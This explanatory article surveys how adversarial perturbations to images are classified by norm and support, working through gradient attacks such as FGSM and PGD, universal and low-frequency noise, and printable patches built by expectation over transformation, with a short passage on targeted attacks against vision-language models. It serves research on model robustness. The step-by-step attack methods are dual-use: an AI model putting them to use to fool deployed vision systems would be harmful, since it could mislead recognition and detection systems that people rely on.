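# How adversarial changes to images are classified: whole-image noise, patches, sparse and semantic changes

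## What an adversarial perturbation is and how its size is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker makes to an input image so that a vision model, such as an image classifier, pedestrian detector or face-recognition system, gives a wrong output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classes such attacks as evasion, in which the attacker alters the input but not the trained model. Its examples include stop signs that were misclassified as speed-limit signs and printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer pass for someone else. The earliest evasion attacks it lists date from 1988, and in 2004 researchers evaded the linear classifiers used in spam filters. Szegedy and colleagues later showed that deep neural networks for image classification were just as easy to manipulate,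 often with changes too small for a person to notice.

### Images, classifiers and the attacker's search

Each pixel in a colour image holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers divide them by 255, so every value lies between 0 (channel off) and 1 (channel fully on), and one step on the original scale becomes about 0.004. An image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size for classifiers, has 50,176 pixels, or 150,528 values. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write these values as one long list, x. The classifier is a function that turns x into a score for each category, and its label for the image, C(x), is the category with the highest score.

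The attacker starts from an image x whose correct label is known and looks for an altered image

x' = x + d

where d, the perturbation, is a list of the same length as x with one number for each value. The plus sign by itself rules nothing out. Take any two pictures of the same dimensions, a cat and a fire engine, and some d leads from one to the other. If the attacker could submit the fire engine, the label "fire engine" would be no mistake at all, so the definition needs a limit on what the attacker may submit.

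That limit is the constraint set, which contains all the altered versions of x that the attacker is allowed to submit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines a set of allowed perturbations for each image and uses it as the formal statement of the attacker's power. That set contains the perturbations d rather than the altered images, but the two definitions are equivalent. Every constraint set for digital images also requires each value of x' to stay between 0 and 1, since otherwise x' is not an image.

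An attack searches the set for one member that the model gets wrong. Claiming that the model is robust at x means claiming that it gets every member right. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, formulates the search in two ways that treat size differently. The attacker can set a budget, the largest perturbation allowed, and look for the most damaging d within it. Alternatively, the attacker can look for the smallest d that changes the label. The size of that d is the distance from x to the nearest image that the classifier labels differently.

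The constraint set is one part of a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). An attacker with full access (the "white-box" case) has the model's architecture and parameters, whereas one with query-only access (a common "black-box" case) can only submit images and read the results, which may include scores or just the final label.

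The attacker's goal and knowledge don't affect the constraint set, which is the set of images the attacker may submit. An attacker can compute either a road-sign sticker or faint noise with full access to the model or by querying it, and can aim for one chosen label or any wrong one. Researchers who sort perturbations by appearance are therefore sorting them by constraint set.

The exact limits matter when somebody claims to have broken a defence. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence whose designers promise robustness to changes of at most 1.5 under the L2 norm, one of the measures of size defined below. They write that finding adversarial examples with changes below 0.1 under a different measure, L-infinity, would be useful but would not break the defence, because the designers promised nothing about L-infinity.

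### Where the change lies and how large it is

Researchers usually divide perturbations into faint noise over the whole image and strong changes in one place. *Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal et al., 2025) and *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi et al., 2026) both start from this division.

The division combines two separate properties of a change, its location and its size at each pixel. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) treats these as two separate unknowns in the attacker's problem. A change to the whole image need not be faint, nor a local one strong. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) adds noise only inside a chosen region, and *IAP* (2025) describes an adversarial patch designed to be invisible, so both changes are local and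 faint. The one-pixel attack is local and as strong as the range of pixel values permits. Its variants with three or five pixels are also strong, but the altered pixels need not be in one place.

The support describes the first property. It is the set of pixels that d changes, where a pixel counts as changed if at least one of its three channels changes. Researchers describe the second property with a family of measures called Lp norms.

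### Four measures of size

Write d₁, d₂, … dₙ for the entries of d, with n = 150,528 in the case of the 224 by 224 image. The general formula for the Lp norm is

‖d‖ₚ = (|d₁|ᵖ + |d₂|ᵖ + … + |dₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Four members of the family, counting one that fits the formula only loosely, cover nearly all work on images:

- L0: the number of pixels in the support
- L1: |d₁| + |d₂| + … + |dₙ|, the sum of the absolute changes
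- L2: √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²), ordinary Euclidean length
- L-infinity: max(|d₁|, |d₂|, … |dₙ|), the largest single change

The larger p is, the more the largest entries of d dominate the result. Ten changes of 0.01 have the same L1 size as one change of 0.1. Under L2, the single change is about three times as large as the ten small ones together. As p grows without limit, only the largest entry matters, which gives L-infinity. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so L0 is instead a count of the nonzero entries. L0 is not a norm in the mathematical sense, because doubling every entry of d doubles the other three measures but leaves L0 unchanged.

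Definitions of L0 also differ in what they count. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once, however many of its channels change, because they see little sense in letting an attacker alter a pixel's red but not its green. The software library that *Foolbox* (2017) introduces counts each channel value separately, so a pixel that changes in all three channels adds three. The L0 figures below are numbers of pixels. Figures from different papers may also be on different scales. A change from black to white in one channel is 1 on the scale used here and 255 on the scale of the image file.

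A budget sets the maximum size of a perturbation under a given norm, which defines the set of images the attacker may use. Researchers usually write the limit as epsilon for L1, L2 or L-infinity, and as k for the number of pixels changed (L0). They call the set of all images within epsilon of x a norm ball. An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to epsilon, while an L0 budget lets the attacker change at most k pixels, each by any amount that leaves a valid image. Carlini and Wagner named L0, L2 and L-infinity as the three widely used measures in 2016, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) gives the same three as the common choices.

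### Three perturbations of one image

Suppose an attacker alters the 224 by 224 image in one of the following ways.

A. Every value moves by 8/255, up or down. This is faint noise over the whole picture.

B. A square patch of 50 by 50 pixels replaces part of the picture, changing every value inside it by 0.5. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) reports tests with patches of this size, and with patches of 25 and 10 pixels, on images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

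C. One pixel changes by 1 in all three channels. This is possible only if each channel starts at 0 or 1, as when a black pixel turns white.

| Perturbation | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | L0 (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: faint noise everywhere | 0.031 | 12.2 | 4,722 | 50,176 |
| B: 50 by 50 patch | 0.5 | 43.3 | 3,750 | 2,500 |
| C: one pixel | 1 | 1.7 | 3 | 1 |

The entries follow from the formulas. For A, the L2 figure is 8/255 times the square root of 150,528, and for B it is 0.5 times the square root of 7,500, the number of values in the patch.

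By L-infinity, the noise (A) is the smallest of the three and the single pixel (C) is the largest, with the maximum possible change. L0 and L1 reverse that order. By L2, the single pixel is again the smallest, but the patch (B) is the largest. The patch changes only a twentieth of the values, but it changes each by sixteen times as much as the noise does, and squaring gives larger changes more weight. Calling a perturbation "small" is therefore meaningful only when the norm is specified. Even L0 and L1 agree here only because of the particular numbers in these examples. If the patch's values changed by more than 0.63 on average, it would be larger than the noise in L1 but still smaller in L0, because it would still cover only 2,500 pixels.

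Budgets chosen for one kind of change can also be too loose for another. An L-infinity budget must be at least 0.5 to allow B, but changing every value by up to 0.5 is enough to turn any photograph into a flat grey rectangle. An L2 budget of 43.3 allows B, but it also allows noise that changes every value in the image by 0.11, or 28 steps on the 255-step scale, more than three times the strength of A.

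Perturbations with the same norm can also distribute their changes very differently. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) studied this for L1 in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, using a budget of 20 for ImageNet photographs, far below the totals for A and B. An attacker could reach an L1 norm of 20 by moving 20 values all the way from 0 to 1, or by moving all 150,528 values of the example image by about a thirtieth of one step each.

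Shirian and colleagues then kept the L1 budget and added a cap on the change to any single value. They ran three existing attacks on ordinarily trained models, in 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset. With caps of 32/255 or tighter, the attacks kept a median of 97 per cent of their original success, while the median peak change fell by 80 per cent. In one ImageNet case, a cap of 4/255 lowered the success rate only from 89 to 85 per cent. Results varied more for adversarially trained models, which are trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels. For ordinarily trained models, at least, the large isolated changes typical of L1 attacks seem to result mostly from the search methods, and attacks with the same budget can usually succeed with smaller changes spread over more values.

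Shirian and colleagues describe the spread of a perturbation by dividing the square of its L1 norm by the square of its L2 norm; neither norm measures spread on its own. When all the changed values move by the same amount, this ratio is the number of changed values: 150,528 for A, 7,500 for B and 3 for C. When the amounts differ, the ratio gives an effective number of changed values, to which values that barely move add little.

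Researchers chose norms partly because they are easy to compute and partly because they roughly approximate what a viewer would notice. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measure matches human judgement perfectly, and *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of slight rotations, which people hardly notice but which produce large Lp distances.

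A more basic limitation for sorting perturbations is that Lp norms depend only on the amounts in d, not on their positions. If the 2,500 pixels of patch B were scattered over the image, with each value still changed by 0.5, all four norms would stay the same. No Lp budget or combination of Lp budgets can therefore separate a patch from a scatter of dots. A constraint set for patches has to restrict the support of d, meaning the set of pixels that change.

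Nakagawa and colleagues show one way to write such a restriction. They divide the pixels into groups that do not overlap, and give each group g a switch G_g that is 1 if the attacker picks that group and 0 if not. The constraint set then consists of all images for which

‖d_g‖₂ ≤ ε · G_g for every group g, with exactly k switches set to 1

where d_g is the part of d that falls in group g. Where the switch is 0, the right-hand side is 0 and nothing in the group may change. If patch B happens to fill exactly one group, k = 1 and ε = 43.3 are enough to admit it, and faint noise over the whole image is out. The fit to a patch is still not perfect. A patch that straddles the borders between groups needs a larger k, and once k is 2 or more, nothing in the formula requires the chosen groups to touch, so an attacker could use several separate blocks in different corners of the picture.

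## Faint noise over the whole image

Faint noise over the whole image, like perturbation A, is the most heavily studied class of adversarial perturbation. Its constraint set is the valid part of a norm ball:

all x' with ‖x' − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and every value between 0 and 1, where p is ∞ or 2

The attacker can change any pixel and computes a new d for each image. *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced a public leaderboard for defended classifiers, set budgets that many later papers also use. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists them as an L-infinity budget of 4/255 for ImageNet and either an L-infinity budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a set of photographs 32 pixels square in ten categories.

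Only the L-infinity budget guarantees that the noise is faint everywhere. Attacks under an L2 budget usually produce faint noise too, but the budget also allows large changes to a few values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and with an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker could change all of them by about 2.3 steps out of 255 or change a single value by half its full range.

Researchers justify this constraint set by saying that people don't notice the changes, an attacker can search the set easily, and it allows mathematical proofs. A short calculation is the easiest way to judge the last two reasons, and it also explains why faint noise works.

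### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start with a model that computes a single score by multiplying each value of the image by a weight and adding up the results:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Adding d to the image changes the score by w·d, which is the sum of the products wᵢdᵢ. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker can set each dᵢ anywhere between −ε and ε without affecting the others. The product wᵢdᵢ is largest when dᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, and it then equals ε|wᵢ|. The best perturbation is therefore

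d = ε · sign(w), which raises the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

To lower the score, the attacker reverses every sign. If the weights have average size m, the change is εmn.

For the 224 by 224 image, with n = 150,528, a budget of 4/255 and weights of size 0.01, each value changes the score by less than 0.0002, but the total change is 23.6. Noise of the same strength with random signs typically moves the score by only about 0.06, because most of its contributions cancel out. The computed noise is about 388 times as effective, a factor equal to the square root of n. Random noise can therefore barely affect a classifier that still fails on computed noise that looks much the same.

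A model's vulnerability depends on the size of ε‖w‖₁ relative to the scores that real images receive. If the weights stay the same size as images grow, the change in score, εmn, grows too. But w·x is also a sum of n terms, so a larger image may have a larger score for the attacker to overturn, and high resolution alone need not make a model vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues measured the effect of the attack on a linear model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digits. With ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent. A change of that size, 64 steps out of 255, is not faint, but the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them.

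The same reasoning works for other norms. If ‖d‖ₚ ≤ ε, a linear score can change by at most ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. L-infinity and L1 are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual.

For L2, w·d equals the length of w times the length of d times the cosine of the angle between them. The attacker does best by pointing d in the same direction as w, so d = εw/‖w‖₂ and the score changes by ε‖w‖₂. For L1, each unit of budget spent on value i changes the score by |wᵢ|, so the attacker spends the whole budget on the value with the largest weight. A model with just three values, weights (3, −1, 2) and ε = 0.1 gives these results:

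| Budget | Best perturbation | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.60 |
| L2 | (0.080, −0.027, 0.053) | 0.37 |
| L1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.30 |

The norm therefore shapes the perturbation as well as limiting it. L-infinity produces noise of equal strength everywhere, L2 produces noise in proportion to the weights, and L1 produces a single dot. (In a real image the dot soon reaches 0 or 1, and the attacker moves on to the next-largest weight. How sparse such attacks are in practice is a matter for the section on scattered pixels.)

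Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they come close, because designers choose components that behave linearly to make training easier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks that divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the path towards the adversarial image crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

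It rules out the literal version. But a count of boundaries doesn't measure how much the slope changes at each one, and if the slope changes little, the sum above is still a fair guide over short distances. It is a worse guide over longer distances. Mądry and colleagues found that successful perturbations correlated less with the gradient at the original image as the budget grew.

### Searching the norm ball

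For a neural network, the gradient takes the place of w. The attacker needs a loss function L, a number that grows as the model's answer for the correct label y gets worse. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, then has four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises with each value of the image.
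3. Keep only the sign of each entry, multiply by ε and add the result to the image: x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).
4. Clip any value below 0 or above 1.

To get a specific wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label instead and subtracts the step. For an L2 budget, the attacker replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient divided by its L2 length, as in the linear case.

The method needs only one gradient and works well on undefended networks. With ε = 0.1, Goodfellow and colleagues caused a CIFAR-10 network to misclassify 87 per cent of images, and the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6 per cent. On ImageNet, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Kurakin and colleagues recorded error rates of about 63 to 69 per cent for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. The sixteenfold increase in budget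 changed the error rate by only about six points, probably because the attack takes a single straight step and the gradient at the original image poorly predicts the loss as far away as 32/255.

Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. It starts from a random point in the norm ball and repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π projects the image to the nearest point in the constraint set. For L-infinity, this means clipping each value to within ε of its original and then to the valid range. For L2, it means shrinking d to length ε whenever it is longer. For example, under L-infinity with ε = 8 and α = 2, a value that was originally 128 on the 0–255 scale must stay between 120 and 136. If the random start puts it at 131 and the gradient is positive for three steps, it moves to 133, then 135, then 137, which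 the projection clips to 136.

Norm balls are appealing largely because projecting onto them takes almost no computation, whereas projecting onto the set of images that "look the same to a person" would first require someone to define that set. Mądry and colleagues also checked whether the search gets stuck by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points for five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, even though the perturbations were far apart and nearly perpendicular. The group conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would do much better.

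That is good evidence for the networks they studied, but it doesn't settle the matter for every defence, because an attack may fail only because it searched badly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be weaker than first reported. They also note that computing the exact worst case is NP-hard in general (no known algorithm solves every such problem efficiently). They suggest looking for contradictory results, such as a defence that scores higher against an attacker with full access than against one who can only send queries. The stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one, so this result means that the stronger attacker's search failed.

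For a linear score, the calculation above is also a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the label if the score clears the threshold by more than ε‖w‖₁. For deep networks, certified methods give lower bounds on robustness, which *RobustBench* leaves out of its rankings because they are often well below the true robustness. A proof for one norm also may not give a useful guarantee for another. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) found that, for models with L-infinity guarantees, the provable upper bound on error under its L2 budgets was above 99 per cent, which guarantees an accuracy of less than 1 per cent.

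### Noise with added structure

The class as defined gives each image its own perturbation. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) instead looked for a single perturbation v that works on most images. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives two conditions: v must stay within the norm budget, and adding it must change the label of a randomly drawn image with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure rate the attacker will accept.

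To build v, the algorithm starts from zero and works through a sample of images. For each image, it finds the smallest extra change that pushes the image plus v over a decision boundary, and adds that change to v. It stops when v fools enough of the sample. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), another survey, notes that a small part of the dataset is enough to build v, and that v also works on networks with other architectures. Once v is built, the attacker can add it to new images without further computation.

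Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the existence of universal perturbations surprising, and for deep networks it was. In a linear model they are expected, because adding noise d changes the score by w·d for every image x. The noise can cause errors only on one side of the decision boundary, since it pushes images on the other side further from it. In deep networks, universal perturbations suggest that the decision boundaries around different images run in similar directions, which is how the group interprets them.

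Universality does not affect how an attack is classified here, because each altered image must still lie in the same norm ball. It adds only the requirement that the same perturbation be used on different images, which an attacker can impose on patches as easily as on noise.

The discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad, low-frequency ones that cross the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018), Guo and colleagues searched for adversarial noise using only the low-frequency waves. They reasoned that image classifiers probably rely mostly on broad patterns, so a larger share of low-frequency perturbations should be adversarial. Random low-frequency noise did fool classifiers far more often than ordinary random noise. This helps an attacker who has no access to the model's gradients and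 must find a promising direction by trial and error.

*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) restricts a perturbation to low frequencies by transforming it into frequency components, setting the unwanted ones to zero with a mask, and transforming it back. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels, keeping the lowest 128 by 128 components leaves 18.3 per cent of them. The perturbation still covers the whole image, because a low-frequency wave changes nearly every pixel. A viewer would see soft blotches instead of grain, but Lp norms don't measure this difference.

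*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes a problem with restricting the noise's frequencies under an L-infinity budget. The sign step turns a smooth wave into a square one that jumps between −ε and ε, and these sharp jumps add high frequencies to noise that was meant to be low-frequency. L2 steps only rescale the wave, so they don't add high frequencies.

### How a global change can act locally

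Noise may cover the whole image and still do most of its damage in a few places. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, shows a way to look for this. Many classifiers reduce a 224 by 224 image to a coarse grid, often 7 by 7, with a list of features for each cell. They average the features over the grid and apply a final linear layer to get a score for each category. Because that layer is linear, averaging first and scoring afterwards gives the same result as scoring each cell and averaging the scores:

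score for the image = average of the scores of its cells

Each cell therefore has its own prediction, which the average normally hides. Karjauv ran projected gradient descent against a standard classifier for 20 steps, with "sombrero" as the target label, and recorded each cell's prediction at every step. Individual cells switched to "sombrero" as the attack went on, until they outweighed the cells that still favoured the correct label.

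Karjauv offers this single run on one image as an illustration. In convolutional networks the areas that feed neighbouring cells overlap, and in vision transformers every cell can draw on the whole image, so noise in the same spot may not be the reason a cell switched. The equation does hold exactly for this design, and it averages scores instead of counting votes. If 48 of the 49 cells favour the correct label by 2 points each and the last favours "sombrero" by 100, the classifier outputs "sombrero", because 100 exceeds the other cells' total of 96. A classifier of this type has no built-in protection against one extreme cell, whether the attacker produces it with noise over the whole image or with a strong change in one place.

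### Whether people notice, and whether it matters

Most papers assumed that a small Lp norm means an invisible change. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. About half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and none offered evidence that the norms match human vision.

In one experiment, participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation step by step until they could just tell the picture from the original. Each photograph had ten kinds of perturbation. Of 68 participants, 42 passed all the attention checks. If people judged change by some Lp norm, all the just-noticeable perturbations of a photograph would have the same size under that norm.

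Sen and colleagues found that no Lp norm matched human perception. In the clearest test, two perturbations each changed 288 red values in the cat photograph by equal amounts, so at equal strength they were the same size under every Lp norm. Participants noticed the change at a median of 37 steps when it was around the cat's eyes, and at 62 when the dots were placed at random. On the panda, they noticed a change to a central square sooner than the same change to the whole picture, although the whole-picture change is at least as large under every norm. Three other measures, including one based on a neural network's internal features, also failed. The L3 norm, which is rarely used, came closest.

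The data also show that the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255 doesn't guarantee that such noise is invisible. For fast-gradient noise on the panda, the median just-noticeable change had an L1 size of 1,068,581 on the 255-step scale. This averages about 4 steps for each of the photograph's 268,203 values, the same as the budget. On the macaw, participants spotted noise from projected gradient descent at around 2 steps per value (root mean square), but needed about 8.5 to spot a change that flattened the contrast everywhere. The test made changes easier to spot than they would be for someone who sees only the altered image, because participants knew that something would change and could step back to the original. It also used only three photographs.

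Gilmer and colleagues object more fundamentally that most attackers don't need to hide the change. They looked for a real product or system whose attackers would have to make their changes indistinguishable from the original, and found none. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but the viewers want to see the match and will tolerate odd cropping or a thick border. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down. In these and other cases, which the paper sorts into five attacker situations, a subtle change may help the attacker but isn't necessary.

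Gilmer and colleagues also describe an attack in which the attacker submits ordinary, unperturbed images until the model gets one wrong. Defences against faint noise often raise the error rate on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier. To see how far robustness to noise carries over to other changes, they tested the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had then broken within its L-infinity budget of 0.3. When they altered the background pixels around each digit, without trying to be subtle, accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused errors, with a median of six attempts per error.

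### The norm ball as a minimal test

Defenders of the norm ball usually concede most of this but still treat it as a minimum test. Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness to small Lp changes doesn't imply robustness to realistic attacks, but hold that a model without the former will almost certainly lack the latter. *RobustBench* likewise describes such robustness as necessary but not sufficient.

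The reply is sound when the realistic attacker could also submit the faint noise. Someone who uploads image files can alter every pixel, so the norm ball lies inside that attacker's constraint set, and any failure inside the ball is also a failure in the larger set. Someone putting a sticker on a road sign can't add chosen noise to every pixel the camera records. The ball isn't a subset of that attacker's constraint set, so failing on noise is at most circumstantial evidence of failing on stickers, and the reply depends partly on its qualifier "almost certainly".

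Another argument for the norm ball is that it makes altered images easy to label. Counting a model's errors on these images requires knowing the right answer for each one. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) therefore requires that the region around x contain only images known to share x's class. For nearly black-and-white images such as MNIST digits, it accepts an L-infinity radius of about 0.1. Every image inside such a region keeps x's label, so a computer can mark millions of them, whereas larger changes may need a person to look at each image. The method works even if people notice the noise, as long as the noise doesn't change the image's true class. This is a much weaker requirement than the noise being invisible, and the findings of Sen and colleagues don't challenge it.

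Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm ball as a toy problem, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues think this hasn't happened, because the best defences train directly on the measure and don't seem to generalise. They also suggest that a model with errors in a larger share of the possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow, an author of both papers, disagrees with his co-authors on this. He argues that vulnerability depends on whether an attacker can easily find the errors, repeat them and reuse them against other models. For example, the fast gradient sign method picks out an extremely small set of images, yet it reliably breaks undefended models.

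Robustness to faint noise seems most defensible as a minimal test, because failing it shows that something is wrong with a model but passing it shows rather little. The title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of ImageNet models that hold up comparatively well at 4/255, makes a similar point.

### Results on recent benchmarks

Even the minimal test is far from solved on ImageNet. Bunzel compiled results for the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models on the RobustBench leaderboard. On average, they correctly classified 73.1 per cent of unaltered images and 46.7 per cent of images attacked with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at a budget of 4/255. Models with the same architectures but ordinary training did 8.5 percentage points better on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model correctly classified 93.6 per cent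 of unaltered images and 75.3 per cent of images attacked at the larger budget of 8/255.

These averages give a rough idea of when the defence is worth using. If an ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong and all errors are equally bad, the average defended ImageNet model makes fewer errors overall only when attacked images make up more than about 15 per cent of its input. Few systems face that many, though for some a single successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

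A score at a single budget is also incomplete, because two models that tie at 4/255 may differ widely at 2/255 or 8/255. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues for reporting the whole curve, which shows the share of images a model still classifies correctly as the budget grows.

Faint noise also works on models that describe images in words. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tested targeted attacks, which aim to make the model describe a picture as something unrelated, such as a military tank as an ambulance. The attack succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger budgets, but only about 2 per cent of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget. The paper treats Phi as a robust outlier whose architecture may be worth studying. Phi may be robust, but a success rate that stays flat as the budget grows can also mean that the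 attack's search is failing. Only stronger attacks on Phi could show which explanation is right. Both models are small, so neither figure is much evidence about the largest commercial systems.

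## Visible changes confined to a patch

An adversarial patch replaces one connected region of an image and leaves every other pixel alone, like the 50 by 50 square of perturbation B. The usual formula needs two lists as long as the image x. The patch p holds the new values, and the mask m holds 1 wherever the patch goes and 0 everywhere else. The altered image is

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Where m is 0 the formula returns the original value, and where m is 1 it returns the patch's value. If two neighbouring values are 0.8 and 0.3 and the patch holds 0.1 at both places, both become 0.1.

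Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, define patch attacks with this formula. A full constraint set also needs a collection M of permitted masks, such as all the 50 by 50 squares that fit inside the picture:

all x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p, with m in M and every value of p between 0 and 1

The patch's pixels can otherwise take any value, so M has to limit the attack, as ε does for noise. If M covered the whole picture, the attacker could submit the fire engine again. Faint noise leaves a cat photograph almost unchanged, so the label "cat" is still correct. A patch can change its area completely, and the label is still correct because the cat remains visible. Researchers therefore keep patches fairly small, and some keep them off the main object.

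### Which properties define a patch

Papers on patches tend to describe several properties together, not all of which belong in the definition: the altered pixels are next to each other, they may change by any amount, the patch replaces what was there, the same patch works on many images, and someone could print it.

*ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) defines patches as contiguous blocks of pixels, a condition that no Lp budget can express.

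The definition also allows pixels to change by any amount, but doesn't require large changes. Sharma and colleagues write that local changes must be large to succeed, which is a claim about which attacks work. An attack that makes smaller changes still meets the constraint. Some attackers also keep the patch p within a small distance of a chosen design so that it looks harmless, but the patch may still differ from the photograph underneath by any amount.

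Replacement matters less than the formula suggests. For a single image, replacing pixels is the same as adding

d = m ⊙ (p − x)

so an attacker who may add anything inside the mask, within the valid range, can reach exactly the same images as one who may replace anything there. The difference appears only when the attacker reuses one patch. Replaced pixels look the same in every picture, while added ones mix with whatever lies beneath. An opaque sticker hides the surface under it, so replacement is the right model for printed patches.

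Patches are usually designed to be reused and printed, but attacks without these properties fit the mask formula equally well. Sharma and colleagues describe patch attacks as universal, but Pintor and colleagues compare eleven earlier patch attacks and credit only seven with working on models other than the one attacked. Two of the eleven were not designed to survive changes of position, size or angle, and one of those two builds its patch from a single image. Some researchers never intended to print their patches.

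### Attackers who cannot edit the photograph

Researchers study patches mainly because many attackers can put an object in front of a camera but cannot alter the image it records. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) describe other practical advantages in *Adversarial Patch*. The attacker need not know the lighting, the camera angle or the other objects in the scene. One person can compute a patch and share it online for others to print. Many systems also run without anyone checking each input, and a person who notices the patch may take it for art.

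This explains why a physical attacker would choose a patch, but physical attacks need not be patches. Brown and colleagues cite Kurakin and colleagues, who printed whole adversarial images that still fooled classifiers under different lighting and orientations. They also cite Athalye and colleagues, who 3D-printed objects with subtle surface changes, such as a turtle that a network classified as a rifle. Those attackers controlled the whole print or the whole object. An attacker can also get round the restriction by putting a film on the camera lens. Patches need not be physical either, since someone who uploads files can paste one in without printing it. The mask formula describes which images an attacker may submit, not how the attacker produces them.

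### One patch for many scenes

A sticker has to work wherever it ends up in the frame, so Brown and colleagues optimised a patch for its average performance:

p̂ = the p that maximises E[ log Pr(target label | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here A resizes and rotates the patch according to t and pastes it into image x at location l. E is the average over random images, locations and transformations. The method is called expectation over transformation, and it comes from Athalye and colleagues. Nobody can compute the average exactly, so the attacker estimates it by repeated sampling:

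1. Draw a photograph, a position, a scale and a rotation at random.
2. Transform the patch and paste it in.
3. Find the gradient of the target label's log probability with respect to the patch's values.
4. Move the patch a small step along that gradient, then start again with a new draw.

A pattern that depends on one background gains on some draws and loses on others, so the process favours patterns that work almost anywhere. The logarithm strengthens this preference because it makes failures count far more than near-perfect successes. A draw where the target label gets a probability of 0.9 contributes about −0.1 to the average, while one where it gets 0.01 contributes about −4.6.

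Brown and colleagues tested patches on five ImageNet classifiers, with "toaster" as the target class. In one version, they trained the patch on all five classifiers and averaged the score over them. In a black-box version, they trained it on four and tested it on the fifth. A plain picture of a toaster served as a control. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions in 400 test images.

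Success depended heavily on the patch's size. According to the summary by Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg in *LaVAN* (2018), a patch made with full access to the models had to cover about 10 per cent of the image to work in about 90 per cent of the tested conditions. A disguised patch had to cover about 35 per cent. In a 224 by 224 image, these patches would be squares about 71 and 132 pixels wide. The toaster picture did much worse than the computed patch, so the attack doesn't work just by adding a picture of the target.

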